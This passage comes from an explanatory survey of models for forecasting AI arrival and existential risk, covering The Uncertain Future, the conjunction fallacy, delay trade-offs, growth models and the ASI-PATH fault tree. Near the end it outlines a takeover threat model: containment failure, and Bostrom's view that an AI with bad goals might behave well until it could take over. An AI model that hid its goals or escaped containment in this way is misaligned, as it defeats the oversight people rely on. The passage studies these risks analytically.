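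Rayhawk and colleagues hoped that the separate questions would help people argue productively. If two users, Bob and Jane, disagree about AI, they can compare their answers to find the source of the disagreement. Suppose both give AI a 90% chance of being possible. For 2030, Bob gives a 60% chance of enough hardware and a 32% chance of enough neuroscience, while Jane gives 90% and 6%. Bob's chance of brain-like AI by 2030 is then 17% and Jane's is 5%. If Bob accepted Jane's view of neuroscience, his answer would fall to 3%. If he instead accepted her view of hardware, it would rise to 26%, further from hers. They should therefore discuss neuroscience, since that is why Bob's forecast is higher.

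This works only where the model has parts to compare. For AI that does not copy the brain, users entered a date directly, so two people who disagreed about the date could not use the model to find out why.

### Expert opinions and the anchoring problem

Bob may know nothing about nuclear war. Beside that question he would find published views on the danger, and could adopt one of them while using his own judgment on subjects he knew better. Many of the views came with a button that loaded a matching curve, which the program labeled as the builders' interpretation. They had to interpret, since most of the people they quoted had written sentences rather than distributions. For AI that does not copy the brain, their choices included these:

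| Person | View, in brief | Median of the loaded curve | Chance by 2070 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hans Moravec, roboticist | Fully intelligent robots before 2050 | 2040 | 99% |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Substantial chance by 2033, but under 50% | 2050 | 65% |
| Jeff Hawkins, author of *On Intelligence* | Easier than copying the brain in detail | 2050 | 79% |
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | Probably someday, but very far off | 2098 | 18% |
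| John McCarthy, AI pioneer | Perhaps 5 years, perhaps 500, probably less than 500 | 2150 | 13% |

Some of the curves only loosely matched the statements they were based on. McCarthy made his remark in 2002, and the curve under his name gives less than a 1% chance of success within the five years he mentioned. For disasters other than nuclear war, the builders quoted the astronomer Martin Rees as giving a 50% chance of human extinction this century, and loaded a median rate of 0.5% a year. They seem to have divided 50% by a hundred years. That input implies a risk of about 42% per century, after allowing for the width of the curve and the fact that the disaster can happen only once. Rees's figure also appears to cover every cause of extinction, including nuclear war, which users entered separately.

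The buttons also encouraged anchoring, the tendency of guesses to drift toward any number a person has recently seen, even a random one. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns of this and admits that users who started from the default curves would probably adjust them too little. Yet the defaults and expert views sat next to the entry boxes. The final graph was supposed to show the future "according to you", but it partly reflected which experts the builders had chosen to quote. Asking for the user's estimate first and showing the other views afterwards would have reduced the problem.

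Anchoring on several people who disagree is less harmful than anchoring on one, because it widens the curve. One user described making the error ranges wide enough to include nearly all the quoted experts. The builders considered overconfidence the main fault in made-up probabilities and advised people to widen their curves, so this user may have ended up with better inputs than someone who ignored the experts.

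### Explanations at different depths

Each result came as a graph, with an explanation in ordinary language and a link to the mathematics. The plain-language page for brain-like AI, *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above*, lists three conditions, shows which of the user's answers feed into each, and explains that the program multiplies the probabilities. *A5 Math*, which the builders called the "gory math version", uses a metaphor in which, before history starts, gods roll dice to settle whether AI is possible, then keep rolling to settle when neuroscience has learned enough. It also explains that the graph shows the distribution of all possible histories, not a single random one.

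The friendly page was short, but it left out the most important assumption, that the three conditions are independent. Users had to go to the FAQ to learn this. The page also described the third condition inconsistently, as knowledge of how to code brain-like AI in one place and as brain imaging technology in another. A user who was optimistic about scanners but pessimistic about theory would not have known which opinion to enter.

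The FAQ also answers people who object to giving any probabilities for technologies that do not exist. The builders argue that everyone already acts on rough odds, and that people can rank unlikely things without data. For example, human colonies on Mars are more likely than human colonies on Neptune, which are more likely than badger colonies on Neptune. Anyone who can make such comparisons has some information and can do better than assigning 50% to everything.

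Another worry is that a user might say 5% when a better-informed person would say one in a million. The builders consider this a mild error, because someone who gives an event a 5% chance already expects, 19 times out of 20, to learn eventually that it will not happen. The opposite error is much worse, because someone with consistent beliefs who gives an event a one-in-a-million chance should expect to raise it to 5% or more at most once in 50,000 cases. This argument is about honest belief, however, and not about the consequences of acting on an estimate. A government that spent money on a one-in-a-million danger as if it were a 5% danger would waste a great deal. Elsewhere in the FAQ, the builders do separate belief from action, telling users not to shade their estimates out of caution but to give important scenarios more weight when deciding what to do.

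### The case against a single story

Rayhawk and colleagues used the conjunction fallacy to explain why this approach was worth the trouble when a well-informed futurist could simply describe the most plausible future. The fallacy is the error of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman called Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these, 85% chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

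Perhaps the students read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". To test this, Tversky and Kahneman asked 119 others to rate each statement on a scale, a task that makes sense even when one statement includes the other, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. Training helped. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36% made the error in this version. Critics have since argued that people in such experiments take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". The error also becomes much rarer when the question is about numbers of people instead of probabilities. But it appeared in a bet that did not mention probability, too. Students chose a sequence of colors and would win $25 if it came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% preferred green-red-green-red-red-red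 to the same sequence without its first green, although the shorter sequence must appear whenever the longer one does.

The experiment closest to futurism took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. A second group gave an average of 0.47%, more than three times as high, to a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, a blog post that uses these results to criticize futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, notes that neither group saw the other's question, so nobody could have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

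The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. Participants answered on a nine-point scale on which 0.1% and 0.5% were neighboring values, so the gap between the groups was about one step. Two other comparisons gave smaller differences. The experiments also concerned events that participants thought very unlikely, whereas futurists think their favorite scenarios are likely. But the experiments do show that adding a plausible cause to a forecast can make it more convincing while making it less probable, and that professional forecasters make this mistake too. Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome is feasible. Some AI forecasters defended their return to detailed stories in 2025 on roughly the same grounds.

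The fallacy may also affect answers to the application's own questions, because if detail makes an event seem more probable, a question without detail may draw estimates that are too low. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, the average estimate was 2.2%. For a flood of that size caused by a Californian earthquake, it was 3.1%. The builders warned, beside their question about disasters other than nuclear war, that a nuclear war between the United States and China over Taiwan may seem more probable than nuclear war for any reason. But they still asked for a single estimate covering everything from engineered plagues to economic collapse.

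### Does estimating piece by piece help?

The program multiplies the probabilities that users enter, which prevents the conjunction fallacy because a product of probabilities can never exceed any of its factors. The result can still be wrong if those probabilities are wrong. If the evidence supports 80% for each of three independent conditions and a cautious user enters 60% for each, the program gives 22% instead of 51%.

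The builders argued only that two ways of reaching an answer are better than one, so a user whose overall impression differs wildly from the calculated result knows that at least one of them is wrong. It is not obvious which to trust, because the calculation may have corrected bad mental arithmetic, or the impression may have drawn on knowledge that the questions missed.

Psychologists had already tested whether breaking an estimate into parts, known as decomposition, makes it more accurate. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalyzed two published studies covering 15 problems. Decomposition improved accuracy on the nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, but not on the other six. They then ran experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates on 10 problems, and again found that decomposition helped when the values were extreme and uncertain.

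Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose a direct guess at a very large number is typically wrong by a factor of 30. If people instead guess three parts that multiply to give that number, each to within a factor of 3, and the errors are independent, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 7. But if the direct guess is wrong by only a factor of 2, and each part by a factor of 1.6, the product is wrong by a factor of about 2.3, slightly worse than the direct guess.

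The benefit depends heavily on the errors being independent. If all three guesses in the first case are too high by a factor of 3, the product is too high by a factor of 27, and nearly all the benefit is gone. MacGregor warns in *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later chapter for forecasters, that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors. The errors in The Uncertain Future's hardware and neuroscience estimates are correlated, as its builders knew.

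The experiments therefore support decomposition for some of the application's questions more than for others. Decomposition has helped with huge numbers in unfamiliar units, such as the computing power needed to imitate a brain. A date a few decades away is not that kind of quantity. The experiments also compared single guesses with true values, while the application produced a distribution over dates that nobody could yet check. They therefore provide no direct evidence that its dates were more accurate than a thoughtful person's direct guess. The case for using the application to locate disagreements is stronger because it does not depend on accuracy.

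### What users made of it

One user who discussed the application online got a 70% chance of brain-like AI by 2070, a 90% chance of AI of any kind, and a 48% chance of a disaster that would interrupt research. The median date for the end of business as usual was about 2029. The user concluded from these graphs that policy should aim to prevent wars and other ordinary disasters while delaying AI, then asked whether this was a misreading.

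The question was a good one. The user had noticed that a later disruption was more likely to be AI, but none of the graphs showed which event came first or how likely AI was to turn out badly. Anyone deciding whether to delay AI would need to know both.

The same user did not fully endorse the results. Some of this person's beliefs could not be entered as answers to the questions, for example that a small nuclear exchange might increase military spending on research, or that parents might select embryos for superficial charm and so reduce the quality of science. The 2070 end date also seemed to pull the estimates toward that year. Both complaints concern the model's structure, which users could not change.

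### The code, the planned platform and other forecasts

Programmers wrote most of the application in the summer of 2008, according to *Uncertain Future*, the Singularity Institute's note accompanying the source code. The Institute announced the release in December 2009 and made the code freely available in February 2011. In *The Uncertain Future Forecasting Project Goes Open-Source* (2011), it advertised the application as the first on the web for "rigorous, scientific forecasts" of such technologies. Two years earlier, Rayhawk and colleagues had more cautiously called it an early trial project with many simplifications.

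They had also planned a larger platform on which people could build models together by adding variables, data and causal links as separate modules. The Institute wrote a grant proposal for improving the application, but the platform does not seem to have been built. Few programmers took up the released code. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists a copy that a developer put on the code-sharing site GitHub on April 27, 2012 and last changed two days later. By January 2025, four people had marked it as a favorite and one had made another copy.

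The technology also aged badly. The application was a Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web page, and some of its features failed in common browsers from the start. By 2013 users were asking for a version without Java, which browsers were abandoning. When riceissa got the applet running outside a browser in 2020, the calculator still worked, but much of the teaching material no longer did. The buttons that loaded the experts' estimates were broken, so a user had to copy the numbers by hand.

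It is hard to tell how much other forecasters drew on the application in these years, since people can borrow an idea without copying code. The Institute was also involved in a quite different approach, studying predictions people had already made. Its researchers Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI, the earliest from the 1950s. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed the collection in 2012. They also used research on biases to argue that experts should not be expected to be especially good at predicting when AI will arrive. If they were right, Bob gained little by deferring to the quoted experts on AI, and perhaps little on nuclear war, where forecasters also get almost no feedback.

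Later surveys found more agreement than the application's quotations suggest. *Predictions of Human-Level AI Timelines*, from AI Impacts, reports that all six surveys asking for the year with a 50% chance of human-level AI had medians between 2040 and 2050. This agreement doesn't show that the dates are accurate, however, and readers can't tell how to revise a median date given without reasons when, say, computing power gets cheaper faster than expected. With a model that has separate inputs, they can change the relevant input and recalculate the date.

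Anders Sandberg of the University of Oxford returned to such a model in 2014, using Monte Carlo simulation to estimate when brain emulation might arrive. His subject overlaps with the application's route to brain-like AI, but this is poor evidence that he borrowed from it, because he and Bostrom had already published a roadmap for brain emulation in 2008. Rayhawk and colleagues cited that roadmap in their 2009 paper.

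## How the pace and order of technologies change total risk: models from 2014 to 2025

The Uncertain Future could not help users decide whether governments should delay AI. The program ended every history when AI arrived, so it could not compare a world that gets AI in 2035 with one that gets it in 2045. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made this comparison possible by distinguishing state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of a planet undefended against asteroids, where a strike by 2030 is more likely than a strike by 2029. A step risk comes from a transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field. Humanity takes that risk once, and its size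 has no general relationship to how long the transition takes.

A state risk appears as a plateau on a graph of the hazard rate, and a step risk appears as a narrow spike. There is always some reason to leave a plateau quickly, because its risk adds up over time. Delaying a spike does not by itself change the total risk, so whether to wait depends on what people would do with the extra time.

### Why the order of arrival matters

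Suppose AI carries a 10% chance of existential catastrophe and advanced biotechnology a 5% chance. If neither affects the other, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.95, so the total risk is 14.5% whichever arrives first.

But a superintelligent AI that turned out well might be able to prevent anyone from misusing biotechnology. If it always could, a world that got AI first would face only the 10% risk from AI, instead of the 14.5% total risk it would face if biotechnology came first. It can also be safer to get another technology before AI. If a technology for enhancing human intelligence carried a 1% risk, but the smarter researchers then halved the risk from AI, getting it before AI would reduce the total risk from 10% to about 6%.

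Speeding up AI so that it arrives before biotechnology would give researchers less time to make AI safe. In the example, doing so is worthwhile only if it leaves AI's own risk below 14.5%. Bostrom preferred "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. McAleese (2022) notes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that slowing biotechnology puts AI first without reducing the time for AI safety work.

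Other inventions may change the world before advanced AI arrives. *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) lists developments that might come first, such as very cheap energy, powerful tools of persuasion or a global catastrophe. Readers enter a probability for each, and a button draws a random future. Kokotajlo once concluded that the probabilities entered had been too high, because the resulting futures looked too crazy. Anyone who gives 25% to each of 40 developments should expect ten of them to happen, which is easy to miss when judging one at a time. Like The Uncertain Future, the button ignores correlations. Kokotajlo's partial remedy was to draw only five years at a time and revise the probabilities before the next draw, so that earlier events could affect later ones.

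### What a year's delay costs

Let p be the chance that the AI transition ends in existential catastrophe, and h the yearly hazard of existential catastrophe from everything else. Assume for now that a safe AI puts an end to the other dangers. If AI arrives after T years, then

P(survival) = e^(−hT) × (1 − p)

If other dangers carry a risk h of 0.2% a year and the transition risk p is 10%, creating the AI today means a total risk of 10%. Waiting a year without making AI any safer raises the total to 10.18%. A year's delay therefore lowers total risk only if it cuts the transition risk by more than (1 − p)(e^h − 1), or about 0.18 percentage points. This is slightly below 0.2 because in a tenth of futures the AI would have been disastrous anyway, so the other dangers add no further risk there.

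The required cut, in percentage points, changes with both numbers:

| Other dangers, per year | AI transition risk 2% | AI transition risk 10% | AI transition risk 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.2% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Whether delaying AI for a year of safety work lowers total risk depends mostly on the annual risk from other dangers, but the risk from the AI transition affects how hard the necessary cut is to achieve. If other dangers carry a 1% risk of catastrophe a year and AI's risk is 2%, the year of safety work must cut AI's risk by about half. If AI's risk is 50%, cutting it by about a hundredth, to 49.5%, is enough.

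The same reasoning gives the best length of delay. Suppose the transition risk from AI starts at 10% and safety research reduces it at a rate of 5% a year. If other dangers carry a risk of 0.2% a year, total risk is lowest, at 7.5%, after a wait of about 19 years, when the transition risk has fallen to 3.8%. If other dangers carry a risk of 1% a year, even the first year of waiting adds more risk than it removes.

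All of this assumes that a safe AI would end the other dangers. If it removed only half of them, waiting a year would add half as much risk, and the required cut in the main example would fall to 0.09 points.

### McAleese's estimates for AI

McAleese quantified this trade-off using estimates from *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and much lower for natural disasters. Together these state risks come to about 0.003% a year.

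McAleese guessed that a superintelligent AI created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He also guessed that each year of research on alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that are good for people, would lower that chance by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years. Under these assumptions, the benefit of a year's delay would be about 300 times the harm.

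However, state risks are the smaller part of the danger from sources other than AI. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen man-made dangers, and 1 in 50 from other man-made dangers. McAleese treated these as step risks and combined them into a total of about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. He concluded that accelerating AI might be safer if the other step risks were growing or were larger than the risk from AI.

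The value of a delay depends on what happens during it, so comparing the total risks is misleading. If an 8% risk from other dangers is spread evenly over a century, each year of delay adds only about 0.09%, less than a tenth of the reduction McAleese expected from a year of alignment research. At a 50% transition risk, delay would reduce total risk even if that research achieved only a twentieth of what he guessed. But if all the other dangers fell within one decade, after AI's risk had dropped to 10%, each year of waiting through that decade would add about 0.8 percentage points and nearly cancel the gain from research.

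The guess about alignment is the weakest number in the calculation. McAleese assumed steady progress, although the easy problems might run out or the field might grow quickly. Delay could also add to AI's risk, because computers would get cheaper and more groups could afford to build a superintelligence, including some with no safety staff. A war during the delay could also make cooperation on safety harder. McAleese was cautiously favorable toward human enhancement, which The Uncertain Future treated only as something that speeds up AI. Smarter scientists would advance both AI and alignment, but alignment may benefit more because it depends less on trial and error.

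Bostrom, too, thought the state risks before AI were low compared with AI's step risk. In *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of that part of his book, Kenzi Amodei raises the "Great Filter" as an objection, meaning the unknown obstacle that would explain why we see no signs of other civilizations. If it is still ahead of us, the dangers of waiting may be greater than they look.

### What the record of survival can show

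Of all these figures, the one for natural extinction has the best evidence behind it. The upper limits from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, described earlier, come from a simple formula. Choose a probability L so low that a survival record with only that chance would be surprising. The highest yearly hazard that still gives at least that chance of surviving T years is

h = ln(1/L) / T

The record of *Homo sapiens* gives the lower of their two limits, 1 in 87,000 a year, when L is 10%. Using the roughly two million years of the genus *Homo* instead lowers that limit tenfold, to 1 in 870,000, the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) cite in *Existential Risk and Growth*. These limits yield a probability that the hazard is low only when combined with a belief about the hazard formed before seeing the record.

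Estimates of natural extinction risk based on humanity's survival may suffer from survivorship bias, since nobody could look back on a history in which humanity died out. Other mammals provide a check, because people would be here to find their fossils whether or not those species had survived. Mammal species typically last on the order of a million years, which is consistent with a low natural risk of extinction.

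The same formula shows why the record helps so little with new technologies. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. With L at 10%, surviving that long rules out only hazards above 2.9% a year, and a hazard of 2.9% would mean a 94% chance of catastrophe in a century. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so T is zero and the formula sets no upper limit on its hazard.

### Is the danger temporary?

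Ord put the total existential risk this century at about one in six. If every century were that dangerous, humanity would have only a 16% chance of surviving ten of them. But Ord argued that the present is unusually dangerous, a period the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils". Since 1945 people have had the power to destroy themselves, but they don't yet have the wisdom to avoid it. Ord thought people could learn to control the main dangers because they are man-made, and that a civilization that did so could last a very long time.

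The philosopher David Thorstad objected that people had mostly asserted this without arguing for it. A long future requires the danger to pass, but that is not evidence that it will.

Thorstad also showed that the value of reducing risk this century depends on how much risk remains in later centuries. If every century carries a 20% risk, humanity can expect four more centuries on average, and removing this century's entire risk raises the figure to five. At a 50% risk per century, it raises the figure from one to two. The gain is one century in both cases, so a more dangerous world does not make protecting this century any more valuable. If the risk is 20% now but 0.1% in every later century, removing this century's risk adds 200 centuries. If the later risk is 1%, it adds 20. The enormous value that some philosophers give to preventing extinction is therefore justified only if the risk falls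 very far and stays low.

Thorstad found that the usual reasons to expect the risk to fall are weak. Settlements on other planets, for example, would help against asteroids but not much against a hostile AI. McAleese instead points to AI itself, assuming that an aligned superintelligence could eliminate all further risks. Economists have offered a different reason that does not require a superintelligence.

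### Growth as a way out

Aschenbrenner (2019), in a first draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, made the hazard rate depend on two quantities:

h = k × C^ε × H^(−β)

C is the world's total consumption, H is its output of safety goods, such as pollution controls and secure laboratories, and k is a constant. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly safety goods lower it. With the illustrative values ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, doubling both consumption and the output of safety goods raises the hazard by about 7%. If consumption doubles, the output of safety goods has to rise to about two and a half times its original level to keep the hazard constant.

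Civilization has a chance of surviving forever only if the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite. The yearly hazard can approach zero without meeting this condition. If the hazard in year t is 1/t, for example, its sum over all years is infinite, so catastrophe is eventually certain.

Whether people shift enough resources to safety depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being can never pass a certain ceiling. People who are already rich then gain little from consuming more and have a great deal to lose by dying, and they spend more on safety even if they care little about distant generations. Aschenbrenner found these outcomes:

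| Effect of consumption (ε) compared with safety (β) | Safety's share of resources stays fixed | People adjust it in their own interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker | Survival possible | Survival possible |
| Somewhat stronger | Catastrophe certain | Survival possible only if γ is above 1 |
| Much stronger | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

In the middle row with γ above 1, the hazard can first rise with growth and later fall. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution. It offers an economic explanation for the time of perils, in which humanity becomes rich enough to destroy itself before it is rich enough to pay for safety.

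Aschenbrenner thought the middle row most likely, because both the danger and the effort to contain it seem to have grown over the past century. But he had no good data on safety spending, and found the bottom row "surprisingly possible". The boundary between the two rows depends on research productivity. With ε = 0.75 and β = 0.4, catastrophe is certain at the low end of the published productivity estimates he used and avoidable at the high end.

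Thorstad criticized this draft for making consumption the source of the danger, when the dangers that worry people most come from technology. In the 2024 version, which Aschenbrenner wrote with the economist Philip Trammell, technology raises the hazard directly, and society can lower it by giving up a share of its potential consumption. If safety spending is effective enough, the condition for survival is again that γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the new model robust to Thorstad's criticism.

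In the model, faster progress lowers total risk if the hazard depends only on the level of technology, because the world must pass through every dangerous level to reach safety and faster progress means less time at each. In an example from *book review existential risk and growth*, a post on LessWrong, growth raises a nuclear risk of 0.2% a year to 0.8% for 20 years and then reduces it to 0.05%. After a century, the cumulative hazard is the same as if the risk had stayed at 0.2%, and from then on the growing world is safer. Stopping at today's technology would keep the hazard above zero forever, which makes catastrophe certain eventually.

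Speeding up technology can improve the chance of survival only modestly. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main illustration, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-run survival is 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology skips a cumulative hazard of about 0.011, which raises that chance by only 0.7 points. In the long run the hazard falls by 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. This is much slower than the decline required in Thorstad's calculation.

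### When faster progress is more dangerous

The argument for speed applies only when all technologies accelerate together, because speeding up AI alone changes the order in which technologies arrive. It also requires safety measures to keep pace with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of how fast technology grows. The cumulative hazard is finite if technology grows slowly, but faster growth makes it infinite and survival impossible.

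McAleese's case for delay depends on a similar assumption, that alignment research needs a certain number of years. Much of the disagreement between the two approaches is therefore about whether safety improves with time or with wealth and technology. AI safety probably improves with both, because researchers can test many safety methods only on capable systems and need time to understand the results.

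Rich societies may also fail to buy the safety they want. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2019 draft, one commenter pointed out that countries may build dangerous weapons for fear of being conquered, however high their consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. Nobody has measured the shape of the hazard function, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) tries a more conservative one in which the danger rises only with the logarithm of consumption.

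For AI, the most important limitation is that the main model deals with state risk. To cover step risks, which they call transition risks, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the speed of invention, raised to a power ζ. If society takes no precautions, doubling the speed has these effects:

- At ζ = 1, the hazard doubles but lasts half as long, so the total risk is unchanged.
- At ζ = 1.5, the hazard rises 2.8 times and the total risk is 41% higher.
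- At ζ = 0.5, the total risk is 29% lower.

Precautions make faster technological development look better in this model, partly because of the assumption that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. That assumption is reasonable for monitoring sewage for new viruses, but not for protective equipment, which every laboratory must buy for itself. If all the risk comes from inventing things, the safest course is to stop inventing altogether.

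Combining the two kinds of risk gives an intermediate answer. In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate can be finite if faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous, but it remains positive as long as there is any state risk. A world growing faster than this rate would be safer if it slowed down, but the result does not show whether the actual world is growing faster or slower than that.

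### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studied how much extra danger a society should accept from AI in return for wealth or longer lives. In the simpler of the paper's two models, people can run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. They should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption, roughly $250,000 against $40,000.

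At γ = 1 the value of life rises slowly with wealth, so people in the model should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2 they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is only five and they should never start. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up", so the model shows how the decision depends on the danger but doesn't estimate the danger.

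The second model calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting, rather than choosing a figure for the risk. Jones also considered an AI that halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and an extreme case in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
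| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because well-being has an upper limit. Longer life justifies much more risk, because the possible gain and the possible loss are both years of life. Bostrom had earlier made a related argument, recorded in *Superintelligence 27*, that most people alive now will die within a century anyway, so if only their interests count, there is a case for getting advanced technology soon.

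In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future makes a society more careful if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk for such a society rises to about 91% in the infinite-consumption case, even at γ = 3. This is because Jones adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live and keeps the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster permanently. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling lifespans doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50%.

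These high figures depend on the model's assumption that a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people reject this assumption. Someone who thinks extinction is worse, because it also prevents all later generations, would accept less risk.

The second model also compares only using the AI now with never using it. Jones acknowledges that waiting for a safer AI may be better than either. At γ = 2, with 10% growth and no effect on the death rate, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%, so a 10% risk is too high. If safety research lowered the risk by one percentage point a year, as McAleese guessed, it would fall below the limit in a little over five years, and waiting longer might be better still. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a blog post that adds the option of a pause to Jones's model, at first had a coding error that hid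 some of the best pauses. With the corrected code, released in August 2025, pausing was the best choice in some of the cases.

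## Models of how AI could cause catastrophe, 2016–2023

McAleese and Jones each put the danger from AI into their calculations as a single guess. Between 2016 and 2023, other researchers tried to work out that number by listing what would have to happen before an AI could cause a catastrophe. Most of them then asked how likely each step was.

### ASI-PATH, a fault tree for superintelligence

Engineers use fault trees to study accidents at nuclear power plants. A fault tree is a diagram with the accident, called the top event, at the top. Below it are the events that could cause it, then the causes of those events, and so on. Logic gates join the levels. An AND gate means all the lower events must happen to cause the upper one, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. If a pump and its backup each have an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail (AND) is 1%, and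 the chance that at least one fails (OR) is 19%.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied this method to AI and called the result ASI-PATH. Its top event is a major global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence. They considered only AIs that become superintelligent by repeatedly improving their own software or hardware, starting from a "seed AI" that people build. For the top event to happen, the AI must gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and it must then act unsafely. Each of these has three conditions:

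| The AI gains a decisive advantage | The AI acts unsafely |
| --- | --- |
| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | People fail to give the AI safe goals |
| People build a seed AI | The AI does not make its own goals safe |
| Containment fails | Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely |

All the gates here are AND gates, so preventing any one of the six conditions would prevent this kind of catastrophe. The tree also has OR gates further down. For example, people could build a seed AI by designing something new or by emulating a whole human brain. Emulation would require scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model.

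A fault tree shows only how things could go wrong, so Barrett and Baum added parts of an influence diagram to show what people could do about it. An arrow runs from each possible decision to the events whose probability it could change. They included five interventions: review boards for risky research, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of AIs, and the use of some AIs to restrain others. One intervention can have several arrows, because its effect may vary. A review board might stop a large, dedicated project but have little power over an AI that emerged from a network like the internet. Enhanced humans might keep up with an AI that improved slowly, but not with one that improved very fast.

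In some places Barrett and Baum did not know which gate to draw. They listed four kinds of safety measure that people could build into a seed AI, including safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI improves, and openness to correction. If any one of these is enough, safety fails only when all four fail, but if all four are necessary, safety fails when any one does. If each has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure is 6% in the first case and 94% in the second. Barrett and Baum labeled the gate "AND/OR?" and left the question to later research.

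They published the model without probabilities because many of the quantities were highly uncertain, and estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research. They still expected the diagram to help with communication and with deciding which early events to watch. Leaving out the probabilities was sensible, since precise values for the four measures would have meant little while the gate above them was unknown.

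A year later, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, added numbers for illustration. They set three of the six probabilities to 1 and based the other three on a disagreement between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom argues that an AI with bad goals might behave well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel expects such an AI to give itself away first, because keeping up a web of lies is difficult. They also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI human values, and about whether an AI might develop good values by itself. The reader decides how much weight to give each of them on each condition, and the model multiplies the weighted averages:

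P(catastrophe) = ∏ (W_B P_B + W_G P_G)

Here P_B and P_G are the probabilities that follow from Bostrom's and Goertzel's views on a condition, and W_B and W_G are the weights.

Suppose Bostrom's view implies a 90% chance of failure on each of the three conditions and Goertzel's implies 30%. Multiplying across the conditions gives totals of 73% for Bostrom and 3% for Goertzel, which average 38%. With equal weights, the formula instead averages their views on each condition to get 60%, then multiplies to get 0.6³, or 22%. Its figure is lower because it assumes the three disagreements are unrelated, so that Bostrom may be right about one condition and Goertzel about the next. If one of them is the better judge of AI overall, 38% is the better answer.

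### Carlsmith's six premises

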